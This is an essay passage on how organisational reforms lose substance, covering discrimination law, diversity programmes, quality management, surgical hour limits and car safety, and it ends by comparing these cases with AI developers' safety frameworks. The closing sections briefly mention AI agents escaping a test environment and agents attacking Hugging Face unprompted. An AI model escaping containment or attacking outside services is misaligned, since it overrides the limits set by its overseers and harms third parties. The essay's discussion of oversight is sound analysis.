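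Personnel managers and lawyers did most of this redefining. Many of the new offices had no real authority to change how the organisation hired or promoted people, which is a clear case of decoupling. Some managers also recast anti-discrimination work as "diversity management", which could cover differences in style of dress as well as race. The meaning of "safety" has widened similarly.

Federal courts increasingly accepted the employers' version of the law, treating an office or policy as evidence that the employer did not discriminate, without asking whether it worked. Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) call this deference. In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, they analysed 989 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1967 to 1999. They found deference in 20–30% of lower-court opinions in the 1970s and 1980s, and in more than 35% by 1999. In the appeals courts,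 the figure rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s.

Employees were less likely to win when judges deferred to an employer's office or policy without examining whether it was adequate. Holding the other measured features of a case constant, each office or policy that a judge deferred to cut the employee's odds of even a partial victory by about two-thirds. The average chance of winning something in the sample was 43%, which would drop to about 20%. The odds fell by about 70% when a judge examined an office or policy and found it adequate, so an unexamined one helped the employer almost as much.

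A judge might decide for the employer first and mention the office afterwards to justify the ruling. Krieger and colleagues could not observe what judges were thinking, but they tested this possibility by comparing opinions by the same judge and by looking separately at requests to end a case before trial, when the law forbids judges to draw inferences against the employee. The link held in both tests and was stronger among liberal judges, who usually favoured employees more. These results make it less likely that judges were looking for excuses, though employers with good policies may also have discriminated less and deserved to win more often.

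In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman calls this process the "endogeneity of law", because the organisations a law is supposed to govern help to decide what it means. In her account, employers weakened the Civil Rights Act without having to lobby Congress. They adopted similar offices and policies until these looked like normal good practice. Most judges had held senior posts in organisations or represented large ones, and they accepted the offices and policies as good practice too.

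### Which measures changed anything?

Some of the employers' measures did help. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) combined a survey of 708 private workplaces with those workplaces' reports to the government on their employees' race and sex from 1971 to 2002. They estimated how the make-up of management changed after a workplace adopted each of seven measures, accounting for lasting differences between workplaces and for trends that affected all of them.

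| Measure | White women's share of managers | Black women's share | Black men's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | +7.6% | No clear change | +4.2% |
| Diversity committee | +13.9% | +29.8% | +10.0% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +8.9% | +14.3% | +14.3% |
| Diversity training | No clear change | −5.9% | No clear change |
| Rating managers on diversity | +5.0% | No clear change | −8.3% |
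| Networking programme | +6.7% | No clear change | −10.0% |
| Mentoring programme | No clear change | +23.5% | No clear change |

These changes are relative to very small starting shares. In the average workplace that set up a committee, Black women's share of managers rose from 1.4% to 1.8%.

The three measures at the top of the table all make somebody responsible for progress. Training, which tries to change what managers think, did little by itself but worked better in workplaces that had also made somebody responsible. Kalev and colleagues explain this with Max Weber's idea that an organisation pursues a new goal only if it gives the job to a specialist with authority. Kim, Kalev and Dobbin later offered a different explanation, that training fails because it treats managers as the problem, while task forces succeed because they involve managers in finding solutions.

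Some outside pressure also increased diversity among managers. Government compliance reviews increased the shares of white women and Black men, and discrimination lawsuits increased the shares of both groups and of Black women. Signing a government contract, which required employers to practise affirmative action, had no such effect. Employers were not assigned diversity measures at random, so one that set up a committee may already have been planning to promote more women. The results barely changed when Kalev and colleagues allowed for unobserved events two or three years before adoption, which reduces this concern.

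### Quality as a success story

A reform can lose its content even when no law requires organisations to adopt it. In the 1980s American companies took up total quality management, a collection of methods, many of them statistical, for finding the causes of defects and continuously improving every process. Factory managers who applied the methods properly measured variation on a production line and changed the process, instead of only inspecting the finished goods.

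*The rhetoric and reality of total quality management* (Zbaracki, 1998) followed total quality management through five very different organisations, using documents, observation and interviews (between 9 and 16 in each organisation, according to AcaWiki). Managers heard success stories from elsewhere and used them to design their own programmes. They then filtered their own experience into new success stories, which other managers heard in turn. Public discussion of quality management became far more optimistic than the results justified.

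Here the managers who ran the programmes redefined the reform. Some did not understand it, and others found the statistics intimidating. As failures stayed hidden, the gap between what firms claimed and what they did widened until workers in some of them had little idea what quality management was, according to Talking About Organizations' *Rhetoric vs. Reality*. The five organisations show how this can happen without anyone planning to deceive, but they are too few to establish how common it was.

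Westphal, Gulati and Shortell studied more than 2,700 US hospitals in *Customization Or Conformity?* (1997). Hospitals that adopted quality management early tended to adapt it to their own work and became more efficient. Later adopters tended to copy the standard version, which brought them legitimacy because respectable hospitals were by then expected to have such a programme.

*Institutionalization, Framing, and Diffusion* (Kennedy and Fiss, 2009) argues that economic and social considerations affect both early and late adopters. A hospital might adopt a reform late because it was waiting for evidence, and an early adopter might enjoy being seen as a pioneer. The date on which an AI company published its first safety framework is therefore weak evidence of why it did so.

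### Surgeons who would not go home

American hospitals used to expect trainee surgeons to work 100 hours a week or more. In July 2003 the body that accredits their training limited them to 80, and a hospital that ignored the limit could lose its accreditation. To leave on time, the most junior trainees had to hand over unfinished work each evening to a night team. Like the limit's supporters, the many experienced surgeons who objected to it argued for patient safety. They said that a good doctor stays with his patients and that handovers cause mistakes.

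Katherine Kellogg, who studies how organisations change, spent two and a half years observing how surgeons responded to the rule. Her *Operating Room* (2009) compares two hospitals. At one, supporters of the reform from several ranks met during afternoon rounds, when defenders of the old system were absent. At these meetings, junior trainees learned that some seniors would back them, and together they worked out how to hand over tasks and answer colleagues who objected. At the other hospital, supporters had no such meetings. A trainee who tried to hand over work faced disapproval alone, and the old practice survived.

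Kellogg calls these meetings "relational spaces". Her later book, *Challenging Operations* (2011), added a third hospital, where reformers did form an alliance but the defenders eventually broke it up. The reform lasted at only one of the three. Three hospitals is a tiny sample, but they all faced the same rule at the same time, so the wording of the rule and the size of the penalty are unlikely to explain the difference.

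We can't judge whether a reform was right by studying who blocked it. In a trial of 117 surgical programmes, published in 2016, patients had about the same rate of deaths and serious complications whether or not their hospital had to limit the length of a single shift. Both groups had to follow the 80-hour weekly limit, so the trial did not test it. On shift length, the results gave little support to either the reformers' argument about tired doctors or the defenders' argument about handovers.

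### Careless workers and careless drivers

In the early twentieth century, American employers commonly blamed accidents on careless workers. The lawyer Crystal Eastman investigated 526 workplace deaths from a single year in the county around Pittsburgh. Her book *Work-Accidents and the Law* (1910) showed that employers could have prevented many of the deaths. By then US Steel had begun a safety campaign, and the slogan "Safety First" soon spread through factories and railways.

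The campaigns combined guards on machines with posters and rallies that told workers to be careful. The posters were cheaper, and they let employers keep blaming workers for accidents, as they always had. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, claimed that unsafe acts by people caused 88% of industrial accidents. He relied on insurance claims and records kept by employers, who had an interest in how the records described the cause.

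Yet there was substance behind the slogan "Safety First". In the 1910s most states passed workers' compensation laws, which required employers to pay for injuries regardless of who was at fault. The historian Mark Aldrich argued in *Safety First* (1997) that the rising cost of accidents gave large companies a reason to take prevention seriously. But the economist Price Fishback found that deaths in coal mines increased under the laws, probably because miners worked in scattered underground rooms where supervising them was expensive.

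*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how car makers similarly promoted the idea that crashes were isolated incidents caused by reckless driving, bad roads or weak policing. These things do cause crashes, but a campaign for better driving did not require companies to redesign their cars.

Ralph Nader attacked this view in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965). He argued that drivers would always make mistakes, but that manufacturers could build cars in which those mistakes were less likely to kill them, for example by replacing steering columns that were pushed into the driver's chest in a crash. General Motors hired detectives to investigate Nader's private life, and its president had to apologise to a Senate subcommittee in March 1966. That September, Congress gave the federal government the power to set safety standards for cars.

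Researchers had studied crash injuries since the 1940s, so Congress had technical proposals to draw on when the scandal broke. American road deaths have since fallen from about 5.5 per 100 million miles driven to less than 1.5. The standards don't account for all of this decline, because the rate had been falling for decades before 1966. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers in safer cars took more risks, and that this cancelled out much of the benefit. Even so, the industry could no longer decide by itself that safety was mainly the driver's job.

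### Ethics staff in technology companies

In the late 2010s, technology companies began hiring large numbers of people to work on ethics. Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd interviewed some of them for *Owning Ethics* (2019) and called them "ethics owners". *Owning Ethics* found that the job was shaped by Silicon Valley engineers' beliefs that clever people could work out ethics for themselves, that a problem should have a technical solution, and that a company could do only as much as the market allowed. To be heard, ethics owners therefore had to offer something like a checklist or a tool that would not slow the product down.

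Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners in 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). Many said their employers mostly reacted to outside pressure, such as bad publicity or a new regulation, and did not reward people for finding problems in advance.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Sanna Ali and colleagues, examines what obstructed AI ethics work in companies, based on interviews with 25 people who did it. Their companies organised work around product launches, so anyone who raised a concern late looked like an obstacle. Managers were judged on metrics, and ethical problems are hard to measure. Few ethics staff had authority over other employees, so they relied on working relationships, which frequent reorganisations broke up. People who raised problems took a personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised groups.

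Even engineers with valuable skills felt this risk. David Gray Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 for *It's About Power* (2023). The engineers' concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist at all. How they acted on them depended partly on how secure they were, because someone who might lose a visa or the rent money along with the job has more reason to keep quiet.

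All four studies rely on what staff told researchers, and frustrated staff may be keener to talk. Their managers might say that some concerns were weak or that the company fixed problems quietly. The studies also deal mostly with fairness, privacy and similar issues, but a frontier developer may give more weight to a researcher who finds that a model can help make a biological weapon.

### How close is the parallel with frontier developers?

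The parallel is closest where a rule leaves the developer to say what compliance means. For example, the White House has told developers to hire external auditors. Unless it defines an adequate audit, the auditors and their clients will gradually settle on a definition, much as personnel managers did with discrimination. After an accident, a court might then treat the existence of an audit as proof of care. The proposal to shield certified developers from some lawsuits would go further. It could work well if the certifiers test whether safeguards stop dangerous behaviour, but if they mainly check that the right documents exist, the law would give developers the benefit that deferential judges gave employers.

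Kroll and colleagues see the same danger in model audits and documentation, which they call "rituals" when nobody has shown that they reduce risk. They want companies to give safety staff senior positions and to reward persistent critics, which fits the finding that assigned responsibility does more than training. Their examples of failure include Boeing, where business pressure suppressed safety work on the 737 MAX. However, they reject the idea of risk from AI "as a disaster in itself", so they would probably want those senior staff to work on different dangers from the ones Amodei has in mind.

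A frontier developer is also harder to check than an employer was. Kalev and colleagues could compare diversity measures only because thousands of workplaces had to report the same figures every year. Nobody can count the catastrophes a safety team prevented, so the nearest equivalent to those figures is a record of smaller failures, such as agents escaping a test environment. The incident reports that SB 53 requires could do for AI some of what injury records did for factories, provided that companies cannot decide what counts as an incident.

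Kellogg's study of hospitals suggests that it also matters whether worried employees can talk to sympathetic seniors without their opponents in the room. The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", had senior signatories, which is a strength in Kellogg's terms because the hospitals' junior trainees needed allies with authority. But employees also need regular meetings to work out what they will do when a particular launch comes up. A public letter doesn't provide these, and reorganisations like the one that ended the Superalignment team can take them away.

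Other parts of the comparison don't hold. Car makers could blame the driver, and AI companies can often blame a user who misused a chatbot, but no user told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. That makes it harder for a developer to treat safety as mainly the customer's job. Safety researchers at frontier developers also tend to have more bargaining power than the ethics staff in the interview studies, because a rival will often hire them within weeks.

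The biggest difference is that some AI founders share the concern about safety. A diversity manager in the 1970s often had to convince the chief executive that there was a problem, whereas Amodei was working on AI safety before he ran a company. He can delay a model himself, while a safety team could only ask for a delay. Personnel managers had no comparable power to make an employer give up revenue for civil rights.

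Even with a sincere founder, decoupling remains a risk. In surgery, the accrediting body and the hospitals' official policies supported the reform, yet the old practice survived at two of the three hospitals because of what happened on the wards. A founder can also redefine the reform himself, with more authority than any personnel manager. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, employees who objected had to argue with leaders who cared about the same dangers and had concluded that stopping alone would make things worse. Such leaders are harder to persuade than a manager who does not care, and it may be harder to notice when commercial pressure has affected their conclusion.

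The founders' concern about safety is also personal, so it may not outlast their control of the companies. Anthropic now has public shareholders, and most of OpenAI's founders have already left. If someone less worried took over either company, its safety framework and safety teams could stay in place while its managers paid them less attention.
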